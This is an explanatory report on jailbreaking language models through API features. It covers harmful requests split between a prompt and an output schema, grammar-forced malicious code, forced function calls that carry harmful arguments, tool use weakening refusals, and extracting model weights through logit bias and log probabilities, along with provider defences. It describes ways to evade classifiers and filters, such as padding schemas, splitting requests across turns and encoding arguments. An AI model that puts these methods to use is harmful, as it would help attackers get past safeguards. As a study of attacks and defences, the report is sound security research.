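The divided attack also worked on more capable models. Without schema screening, its average success rate across the five benchmarks ranged from 94.3% on GPT-5 to 99.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded less often on small models, such as Llama-3-8B (24%), because they often failed to put the request back together. The attack is therefore more effective on models that are better at following complicated instructions.

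Most of the replies also seem to have been useful to an attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure based on the StrongREJECT rubric, compared with 0.87 for AutoDAN-Turbo, a strong attack that uses only prompts.

Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI and Google in early 2025 but can't see what either company has changed internally. They left out Claude because Anthropic's API did not then offer constrained decoding with a schema. Anthropic introduced that feature, *Structured outputs*, as a public beta in November 2025, and it now covers the company's current models.

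### When the format itself is harmless

A format can suppress refusals without containing any part of the request. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) asked ten models to write malicious programs and used a standard Python grammar to restrict their replies to valid code. They left the requests unchanged. An ordinary refusal is not valid Python, so the models had to write some kind of program.

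The test used 502 requests from two benchmarks. A DeepSeek model judged whether each reply was harmful and, separately, whether the code fulfilled the request.

| Models | Measure | Normal reply | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | Harmful | 54.9% | 81.8% |
| Five used through an API | Harmful | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Five run locally | Does what was asked | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five used through an API | Does what was asked | 11.0% | 36.6% |

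The second measure is more informative because many replies that the judge called harmful would not have done what the attacker wanted. On a sample of 100 replies, the judge agreed with human reviewers 87% of the time for the first measure and 85% for the second.

The effect varied by model. On one benchmark, the share of harmful replies rose from 20.3% to 85.5% on MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 60.3% to 63.4% on Llama-3-8B, which had refused less to begin with. On GPT-5, it rose from 32.1% to 55.5%. The grammar still allowed GPT-5 to reply harmlessly with a placeholder statement that does nothing, and it often did. When the researchers removed that statement from the grammar, the share rose to 70.3%.

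The same comparison included an earlier attack that builds a special grammar for each request. It produced harmful replies to only 27.7% of requests on average on the API models. A standard grammar was therefore simpler and more effective, at least for code. It would be less useful for requests that need an explanation in ordinary language, since any format that allows free text also allows a refusal.

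### Keeping a way to refuse

The most direct defence is to let the model leave the format. If the grammar in the limerick example also permitted a refusal token, and that token had the 95% probability that "Sorry" had, its probability after rescaling would be about 98%. Zhang and colleagues propose refusal tokens that no schema can forbid. The token would have to stay available throughout the reply, because a schema can introduce harmful text after the first token.

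OpenAI and Anthropic both document ways to return a refusal that doesn't fit the schema:

| Provider | How a refusal appears | What happens to the schema |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In a separate refusal field or a content item marked as a refusal | The refusal doesn't have to follow it |
| Anthropic | As a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping | The refusal message takes precedence over it |

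*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that OpenAI has put refusals in a separate field since it launched the feature in 2024. OpenAI's current guide also describes a different stop reason for when a filter finds restricted content in a reply. Generation then halts, and the API may return an incomplete object. Developers have to check for both signals, because a refusal doesn't count as an error and may not contain the data their software expects.

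Google's approach is less clear. Google's *Structured outputs* describes how to make Gemini follow a schema, and Google's older *Generate structured output (like JSON) using the Gemini API* treats safety settings as a separate control. According to Dejan's unofficial *Prompt Engineer’s Guide to Gemini Schemas*, responses include safety ratings and a field for feedback on prompt filtering. These fields report what Google's filters found, so they don't establish whether Gemini itself can refuse outside the schema.

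A separate channel for refusals helps only if the model uses it. OpenAI already had one when the divided attack succeeded on GPT-5. The prompt looked harmless, so the model may have had no reason to refuse at the start. By the time the harmful request had formed, the model was already filling in the object.

Reasoning before the answer may help a model notice the problem. Anthropic's current *Structured outputs* guide says that the grammar applies to Claude's direct output but not to its thinking. Claude also receives an extra system prompt describing the required format, which might help it recognize a harmful schema before it answers. There seem to be no published measurements of how much either feature helps. High attack success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that reasoning alone is not enough.

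### Training for replies that must follow a format

Anyone running an open-weight model can remove a special refusal channel, so developers may also want the model to behave safely without one. Zhang, Lu and Li trained three models to prefer an ordinary refusal when they could write one, and harmless code unrelated to the request when they couldn't. For each of 2,000 malicious requests, they paired harmful code with five randomly chosen harmless programs. They varied the programs to prevent an attacker from blocking one predictable response, as happened with GPT-5's placeholder.

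The table shows the average share of harmful replies when the models could write only Python.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

The researchers then let another model revise the grammar up to ten times per request to exclude the harmless replies. The share of harmful replies ranged from 4.4% to 12.6%, so the defence mostly worked. However, it lowered Llama-3-8B's average score on two ordinary programming tests from 53.7% to 46.9%. The scores of the two Qwen models changed by about two points, one up and one down. If a model mistook a legitimate request for an attack, the programmer could also receive an unrelated program with no explanation.

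Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts harmful internal states, offers partial protection. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 50 requests to Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of the simpler schema attack from 84% to 32%. When they combined that schema with a jailbreak prompt, the attack succeeded 78% of the time despite the defence. Circuit breaking didn't reduce the model's overall ability to produce valid objects for ordinary schemas.

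### Screening schemas and finished replies

A provider can give its classifiers the schema as well as the messages. This should catch a harmful request written out in full, but if the request is split between the two, the classifier must understand how the parts fit together. OpenAI also allows up to 120,000 characters of names and fixed values in a schema, enough to surround a few important words with many harmless ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding more harmless words reduced GPT-4o's detection rate for the schema alone from 17.7% to 5.3%.

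An attacker can also send the two parts in different turns. GPT-4o, used as the classifier, caught only 5.3% of these attacks when it checked each turn separately. Checking the full conversation would cover both parts together, but the researchers consider this too expensive to do at every turn. On APIs where the caller resends the history, the provider already has the full text. Screening would still have to avoid blocking legitimate schemas, which often contain long lists of technical terms.

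Classifiers that read the finished reply have an easier task, because the model has already combined the parts. GPT-4o caught 24.2% of the divided attacks when it read the prompt and schema. As the judge, it classified its own replies as harmful for 99.8% of the requests. The comparison isn't exact, since a judge given the harmful goal has an advantage over a classifier that isn't. But the gap suggests that checking replies could stop many attacks that input screening misses.

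Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical because checking replies adds delay and cost, and because an attacker could make a harmful reply look like a record from a legitimate safety test. A classifier would then have to block some real safety research or let the attack through. They suggest tracking which tokens the schema forced and which the model chose. For the most dangerous material, a provider might reasonably block the reply whatever its origin and give approved safety researchers separate access.

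## Function calls and tool definitions

Like an output schema, a tool definition fixes the form of what a model writes, in this case the arguments for a function. It can also contain instructions in ordinary language. In 2024, researchers found that leading models would write harmful text as an argument, though they usually refused the same instructions in a chat message.

### A function call from start to finish

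The newspaper's headline sorter can ask for the full article when a headline is unclear. A call to its "fetch_article" tool has four steps:

1. The newspaper's software sends the headline and the tool definition.
2. The model replies with the function's name and an argument, which here is the headline.
3. The software runs the function and sends the article back in a new message.
4. The model reads the article and chooses a section.

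The caller's own text reaches the model in three places:

| Place | In the newspaper's tool | What a hostile caller could write |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Returns the text of an article" | A false purpose for the function, or a harmful request |
| Argument schema | One required argument, "headline" | Instructions about what the argument should contain |
| Returned result | The article | Any text at all, as if a function had produced it |

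An attacker who runs the application controls all three. The function doesn't even have to exist, because the attacker can read the argument as soon as the model has written it. (Prompt injection through a tool result is a different attack, in which the caller is a victim.)

In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe the settings that could then force a model to call a function. OpenAI and Anthropic let the API user name the function the model had to call. Google let the user require a call and list the permitted functions, which had the same effect if the list contained only one.

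Suppose a tester gives the newspaper's chatbot a function called "save_limerick", with one required argument for the limerick, and forces the chatbot to call it. As with an output schema, the chatbot can't begin with "Sorry" but can still put an apology in the argument. Whether it does depends on whether it has learned to refuse inside an argument.

### First attempts on GPT-4

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) tested function calling in OpenAI's then-new Assistants API. The researchers built a GPT-4 assistant for an invented food delivery service. It readily showed users the full definitions of its functions and called them with whatever input a user supplied. It also suggested and tried a database attack on one of them. GPT-4 sometimes refused calls that looked harmful, such as a transfer of money to a new account, but the researchers found it easy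 to persuade it to make them.

Those attacks threaten the business that runs the assistant. The researchers also tried to use the new features to get answers to harmful requests, and every attempt failed:

- A function told the assistant that any request was safe to answer. The assistant called it, received the answer "safe" and still refused.
- A function returned the harmful request itself. GPT-4 was no more willing to answer than in an ordinary chat.
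- An uploaded company policy told the assistant to answer every question, however unethical. It refused as often as GPT-4 did without the policy.

Wu and colleagues think the attempts in all three tests failed because the harmful answer would have had to appear in the assistant's final reply, while the weakness lay in the function's arguments. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an idea similar to the function that vouched for every request. They attack function-calling models with simulated content moderation records, and argue that jailbreak research has concentrated on prompts and overlooked conversations that mix schemas, arguments and tool results.

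### Harmful answers as arguments

Wu and colleagues put the harmful request in the definition of an invented function and asked for the answer as its argument. In the definition, they also gave the request a fictional setting, specified how the argument should begin, and set a minimum length because models tend to write short arguments. They marked the argument as required and forced the model to call the function. The user's message contained only an instruction to call the function.

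The experiment tested six models on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table shows success rates with one attempt and with up to five, each attempt asking for a different type of text. The last column gives the best result among three other attacks, which disguise requests as code to complete.

| Model | One try | Up to five tries | Best code-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
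| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% | 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The paper's main result, an average success rate of over 90%, is for five tries. With one try, the average is 85%, and the attack does worse than the best code-based attack on GPT-4o. Extra tries helped most on Gemini, where five tries raised the success rate from 58% to 86%. If the tries were independent, at least one of the five would succeed about 99% of the time, so some requests were presumably much harder than others.

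The harmful text could also appear in the final reply, which is normally the only part that someone using a chat website sees. When the researchers told GPT-4o to repeat the function argument in that reply, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests with one try and 96% with up to five. They then built the function into a custom version of ChatGPT, which answered all 50 requests.

Newer models have replaced all six, and the study tested only one function definition. The results therefore show that the weakness existed in 2024 but not how common it is now.

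### Three possible causes

Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the attack's success. Refusal training may have covered chat replies better than function arguments, forced calls prevented the model from declining, and safety filters didn't stop harmful arguments. To test the first two explanations, they repeated the attack without forcing the call, and then with the whole function definition pasted into an ordinary chat message.

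| Model | Forced call | Model may decline the call | Same text in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

The researchers take the low success rates in chat as evidence that refusal training covered function arguments less well than chat. But moving the text to chat also removes the forced call, so the first and last columns differ in two ways, and the middle column is needed to separate their effects.

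Forcing the model to call the function made the biggest difference on all three models, raising the success rate by between 54 and 96 percentage points. The function format alone also seems to have weakened refusals on Claude and Gemini, where the success rate was 34 and 28 points higher than in chat. On GPT-4o it was 10 points lower, but that is only five requests out of 50 and could be chance.

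A forced call resembles prefilling because it also removes the model's first chance to decline. If the newspaper's chatbot would normally call "save_limerick" 5% of the time, and 80% of those calls would contain a limerick in their arguments, forcing the call raises the success rate from 4% to 80%. As with prefilling, the real gain may be smaller when some requests are harder than others.

The models were free to write an apology as the argument, so forcing the call can't explain why the arguments so often contained harmful answers. One of the defences Wu and colleagues tried suggests a reason. They added a short warning to the function's description, telling the model to check whether the function was harmful and, if so, to begin the argument with an apology. The attack's success rate fell to 10% or less on all four models they tested. The models could evidently recognize the harm and refuse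 inside an argument, but rarely did without being told. This fits the idea that refusal training had concentrated on chat. It also fits shallow refusal, because a function call begins with a name and punctuation rather than the words that normally open a refusal.

The evidence on filters comes only from Gemini. Its safety filter stopped 34% and 30% of the requests in two of the code-based attacks, but none in the function attack. Either the filter didn't scan the function's arguments or it scanned them and failed to detect the harm. Even if it had stopped a third of the successful attacks, the success rate on Gemini would still have been about 57%. The lack of effective filtering therefore made the attack easier but probably wasn't the main reason it succeeded.

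### Tool use and refusal in newer models

Several studies from 2026 tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse to carry it out through a tool. The studies didn't use a setting that forces tool calls, and they mostly counted harmful or forbidden actions rather than harmful text in the calls' arguments. The results are therefore better evidence about how far refusal training extends than about the 2024 attack.

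In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under several conditions. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models with tools. The table shows refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | No tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to call the tool |
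|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Showing the models a relevant tool made them refuse less often, even when the prompt told them to answer in words. Across the eight models, the tool's presence accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop in refusals. Some of the difference could come from the scoring, because the researchers used a judge for written replies but looked for actual calls in the tool condition.

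The models could still detect harm when a request involved a tool. A pattern in each model's internal state that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them fairly well in tool requests. But the pattern had to be stronger than in chat before the model refused.

Refusals of tool requests were also easier to break with an adversarial suffix. On requests that Qwen3-32B refused in both settings, a GCG search of up to 40 steps succeeded on 92% with tools and 8% without. On Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 20% and 0%.

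These measurements don't show which stage of training causes the gap. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested the effect of refusal training directly. They trained seven small open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. They then gave the models new harmful requests and a tool that fetched a web page.

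Training on written refusals reduced harmful calls by 19.6 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 on Hermes-3 and 61.5 on Mistral-Nemo-12B, and these models still made at least 94.9% of harmless calls. Such training can therefore carry over to tool use, though some harmful calls remained. The other four runs were inconclusive, mostly because the models stopped using tools properly even for harmless requests. The researchers trained each model only once, and they tested whether it called a tool, not what it wrote in the arguments.

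*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that five open models made unsafe tool calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. An internal signal linked to refusal was weaker in four of the models when tools were present, and a weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of those calls, mainly by making the model use no tool.

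Closed models show a similar gap. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on requests for protected data such as patient records. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the cases where it refused in writing, compared with 7.2% for Claude. The researchers scored the final reply, so a model may sometimes have refused only after calling a tool and seeing the result.

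Claude's better score came largely from avoiding tools. With a neutral system prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80% of the tests, but in 74% of all tests it made no call at all. When they did use a tool, none of the six models avoided forbidden calls more than 24% of the time. A model that stays safe by not calling tools could lose much of that protection if the caller can force a call, though the study didn't test this.

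### Defences when the caller is the attacker

The simplest remedy is to let the model decide whether to make a call, which some providers have since required on newer models. In the 2024 tests, this lowered the attack success rate to between 2% and 34%. But Wu and colleagues expect that developers whose software needs a call every time would have to write more precise prompts to get one reliably.

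Warnings worked better in the same tests, but their position mattered. The table shows success rates with up to five tries.

| Model | No warning | After the user's message | After the function's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who writes the tool definition would leave the warning out, so the provider would have to add it to every request. The attacker could then rewrite the definition to counter the warning. Wu and colleagues didn't test such an attacker or measure how often the warning interfered with harmless functions.

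Rules in the application's own software protect a business from its users, but a hostile caller runs the software and can switch them off. Cartagena and Teixeira's software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from tool results. This reduced leaks of protected data on all six models, but did not detectably reduce the models' attempts at forbidden calls.

Providers can run filters on function arguments before the caller receives them, but Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker might ask the model to encode the text in a way the filter can't decode.

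Safety training on arguments would protect the model itself, even when the caller forces a call, but it needs suitable examples and could make ordinary function calls less accurate. Nawal and colleagues' results suggest that training on written refusals provides part of the benefit, and they propose comparing it with training on examples that teach the model when to withhold a call. Because the model can't withhold a forced call, the examples would also have to include refusals written as arguments.

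## How access to log probabilities was cut back

The main restriction on log probabilities was a response to research on model theft rather than jailbreaks. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities its API returned, because researchers had shown that customers could combine the two features to copy part of a model. OpenAI has since removed log probabilities from its most capable models.

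### What the last layer gives away

Companies that sell access to closed models usually keep the models' size and design secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an API could reveal a model's hidden dimension and the weights of its last layer. The hidden dimension is the length of the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next logits. It is a clue to the model's total size, because larger models usually have longer hidden states.

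The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix:

z = Wx

Here x is the hidden state, a list of d numbers; z is the list of logits; and W has a row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than d, so the logits can't vary independently. In one version of LLaMA, for example, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 logits.

Suppose the newspaper's headline sorter had a vocabulary of only four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. With invented weights, three headlines might give these logits:

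| Token | Weights in W | Headline A | Headline B | Headline C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Politics | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Sports | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Art | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The hidden states are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). An attacker sees only the logits but can work out that column C is twice column A plus column B. Any further headline would also give a combination of A and B, because every pair of numbers is a combination of the first two hidden states. The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stops at 2, which is the hidden dimension. In general, if Z is the table of collected logits,

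rank(Z) ≤ d

and the two are equal once the attacker has collected enough varied prompts.

In a real model, small rounding errors keep the columns from being exact combinations of each other. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had sent slightly more than 2,048 prompts. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden dimension of 768 they estimated as 757. They found that this model effectively used only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision.

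The same table of logits reveals the last layer. In the example, columns A and B equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix that contains the first two hidden states. The attacker doesn't know that matrix and can't work it out from the outputs, since for any invertible matrix G,

Wx = (WG)(G⁻¹x)

The attack recovers W only as WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix, because a model with weights WG and hidden states G⁻¹x would give exactly the same logits. It also recovers only the last layer, because the earlier layers include steps that aren't matrix multiplications.

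### From five log probabilities to every logit

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits, but they scored every token in the vocabulary by combining logit bias with the five log probabilities that OpenAI's API returned. The query attacks described earlier used the same combination to score a single target token.

The attack used the most likely token as a reference and added a large bias to four others, which brought all four into the top five. Subtracting the bias, as in the query attacks, gave the difference between each of those tokens' logits and the reference token's. These differences are enough for the attack, even though the attacker never learns the absolute values.

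At four tokens per query, an attacker needs about 25,000 queries per prompt to cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires at least 4,096 prompts. The total is about 100 million queries, though each can be very short. Finding only the hidden dimension takes fewer queries because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt. The researchers reduced the number of queries further by using logit bias to make the model repeat one token, so that a single query returned log probabilities at several positions.

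OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models and confirmed that the hidden dimensions were correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

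Copying the last layers of Ada and Babbage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers estimated that copying the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct would cost under $2,000 (the paper's abstract lists this model as GPT-3.5 Turbo). They did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, and they deleted the data from the attack.

### A second team and a cheaper method

At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta described nearly the same attack in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected almost 6,000 sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024.

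OpenAI's API sometimes gave different results for the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers handled this by leaving two tokens unbiased in each query. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two tokens' log probabilities, so the gap identified which copy had answered. Using two unbiased tokens left room for three new tokens per query instead of four.

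The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The team guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only make the estimate too high. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so GPT-3.5 Turbo might have used a similar number for each token. OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the figure they found, so the guess can't be checked against their paper.

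Finlayson and colleagues also showed that an attacker who has already mapped a model's possible outputs can recover new ones much faster. In the table above, someone who knows columns A and B needs only the first two logits of column C. Solving a + 3b = 5 and 2a + b = 5 gives a = 2 and b = 1, which determines the other two logits. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimated this would cut the queries needed per prompt from at least 20,000 to about 800. They saw the method partly as a benefit, because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

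### The change in March 2024

Carlini and colleagues write in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that they had the idea for the attack in 2020, realized in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs, and notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited requests that combined logit bias with log probabilities. Anthropic didn't offer logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

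OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped allowing callers to combine log probabilities with "echo", an API option that returned the caller's prompt. Both features remained available separately. Together, they had let callers score every token of a text they supplied. On a model that accepted such requests, an attacker could have scored a whole target sentence in one query, while the query attacks of 2024 could need 36 queries.

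After the 2024 change, a developer reported in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that a logit bias no longer removed tokens from the returned list. The developer also noted that the API now returned up to 20 tokens per position instead of five. Callers could therefore see more log probabilities but could no longer choose which tokens appeared.

This disabled two jailbreak attacks that relied on logit bias. It did not disable random search, which needs the log probability of only one agreeing word. The longer list may have helped random search, because attackers could now see that word's log probability even when it ranked between sixth and twentieth.

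The change also made theft more expensive but did not prevent it. A caller who sees only the model's text can raise a token's bias until the model writes that token instead of its usual choice. The bias needed shows the gap between the two tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is about ten times cheaper when a caller can use token bias and log probabilities together.

### Which models still return log probabilities

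OpenAI's API reference still lists log probabilities and logit bias, but support depends on the model and whether it is reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log probabilities from requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log probabilities as unsupported on both GPT-6.2 models.

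| OpenAI model | Log probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | With reasoning off, in developers' tests |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off, but requests for several alternatives often failed in developers' tests |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | No |

In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that the API returned the log probability of the chosen token on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. These errors look more like faults than a deliberate policy.

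Older models without reasoning, such as GPT-4o mini, remain on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI set October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two of the models that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked.

The log probabilities that the API does return may not be exact. In another forum thread, *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer claims that the API leaves out some special tokens, such as one that starts a function call, and scales up the other probabilities to compensate. If so, the ratio between the probabilities of two listed tokens would still be correct, but each probability would be too high.

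OpenAI's guides list log probabilities alongside temperature and top-p as settings to remove. This suggests that OpenAI was reducing controls for reasoning models generally rather than responding to jailbreaks, though the change also blocks the random search. The search would probably work less well on these models even if they returned log probabilities, because they would write new reasoning for every query. The log probability of the answer's first word would therefore vary even between identical requests.

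An attacker might instead run the search on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off and send the finished suffix to GPT-6 Astra. In 2024, how often such transfers succeeded varied greatly between models, and no test on these two appears to have been published.

Anthropic's API, as noted earlier, doesn't return log probabilities, so the company had no such feature to withdraw.

### Noise, rounding and truncation

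A provider could keep offering log probabilities but make them less useful to attackers by adding noise to the logits. Enough noise would remove the drop in singular values. Carlini and colleagues consider this a workable defence against theft but warn that it could make the model less useful.

Noise would slow a suffix search without necessarily stopping it. If the provider added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each log probability, the search would pick the worse of two suffixes 44% of the time when their true scores differed by 0.1, and less than 5% of the time when they differed by 1.2. The attacker could also average 25 repeats of each query, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 but cost 25 times as much. A provider could prevent simple averaging by always adding the same noise to the same prompt, but the attacker could then get new noise by making small,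 irrelevant changes to the prompt.

Rounding also hides small improvements. If the API rounded to the nearest 0.5, scores of −7.8 and −7.9 would both become −8, but an improvement from −9 to −7.8 would still be visible. Legitimate users would lose precision too, and the newspaper could no longer distinguish a headline that the sorter placed with 55% confidence from one it placed with 67%, because both would have a log probability of −0.5. Rounding offers little protection against theft if logit bias still affects the returned values, since a caller could raise the bias in tiny steps and note when the rounded number changes.

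Truncation means returning fewer tokens. On its own, it barely protects the last layer. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover any token's probability from an API that returned only the top token's log probability and allowed no bias except −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the change reveals the other token's original probability:

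p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Here y and y′ are the top token's log probabilities before and after the bias. In the first section's example, a bias of −1 on "Sports" would raise "Art" from 72.1% to 86.7%, and the formula would correctly give 26.5% for "Sports". The method is much less precise than the one that uses five log probabilities. For a token with a probability of 0.01%, the top token's log probability would change by only about 0.00006, so slight noise or rounding would hide it.

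Truncating the list of log probabilities hinders a suffix search more once logit bias no longer affects the list. If the API returned five tokens instead of 20, more searches would start without any signal. If it returned only the top token, the attacker could still see the log probability of "Sorry" fall as a refusal became less likely, but not whether "Sure" or some other word was becoming more likely instead.

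If the API returned no log probabilities, the attacker would have to estimate them from the text of the replies. When "Sure" has a log probability of −9, only about one reply in 8,100 starts with it, so comparing two weak suffixes could take tens of thousands of queries. If logit bias still changes the text, the attacker could estimate the log probability with far fewer queries by raising the bias on "Sure" until the model writes it. The simplest version of this method took about ten queries per logit in Carlini and colleagues' tests, so a search of 10,000 steps would need about 100,000 queries. To deny attackers this feedback, a provider therefore has to restrict logit bias as well as log probabilities.

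Some defences against model theft would do nothing against jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding false dimensions to the last layer, and doing so made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024. This would mislead someone trying to measure the model. But the defence is designed to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, so a suffix search would still receive nearly the same scores.

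## How providers withdrew prefilling, sampling controls and forced tool calls

Anthropic's API never returned log probabilities, but it did let callers write the start of the model's reply, which OpenAI's did not. Anthropic was still expanding callers' control in January 2025. During 2026 it removed much of that control from its new models, one feature at a time. Anthropic's release notes give the dates:

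| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | – | Callers can prefill replies in requests that include tools |
| August 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Callers can set temperature or top-p, but not both |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefilled replies |
| April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | No values other than the defaults for temperature, top-p and top-k |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No way to turn reasoning off |
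| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | No forced tool calls, and a check for edited history on new accounts |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | The history check applies to all accounts |

Later models mostly kept these restrictions, though some restrictions reached one model family months before another. The security reason Anthropic has given for the history check concerns copying the model, not jailbreaks.

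### The end of prefilled replies

Anthropic used to promote prefilling as a feature unique to Claude. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for setting the output format, skipping introductions and keeping Claude in character during role-play.

Anthropic gave no reason for ending prefilling in its release note for Opus 4.6. A week earlier, on January 29, structured outputs had left beta for three older models, so developers already had a supported way to control a reply's format. Anthropic did not connect the two events in its notes.

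Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* does give a reason: newer models are capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses of prefilling no longer need it. The guide suggests a replacement for each common use:

| Use of prefilling | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing the format | Structured outputs, or a tool with a list of permitted values |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt |
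| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply |
| Repeating instructions in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn |

The third use shows why it was hard to keep prefilling available to developers but not to attackers. The same technique that let a developer with a legitimate request get past a mistaken refusal could also let an attacker get past a correct one.

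The fourth replacement resembles an attack described earlier, in which the caller invents an unfinished reply and asks the model to continue it. With the replacement, however, the model can refuse.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, published the same month, calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models" and says it was removed as part of a change to the API. The card doesn't state that misuse was the reason for the change, or how common such misuse was. Both considerations may have contributed.

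The card distinguishes "partial-turn" prefilling, in which the model continues an unfinished reply, from "full-turn" prefilling, in which the caller invents complete earlier replies. Opus 4.6 blocks partial-turn prefilling but still allows full-turn prefilling. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to full-turn attacks, though less so than other models.

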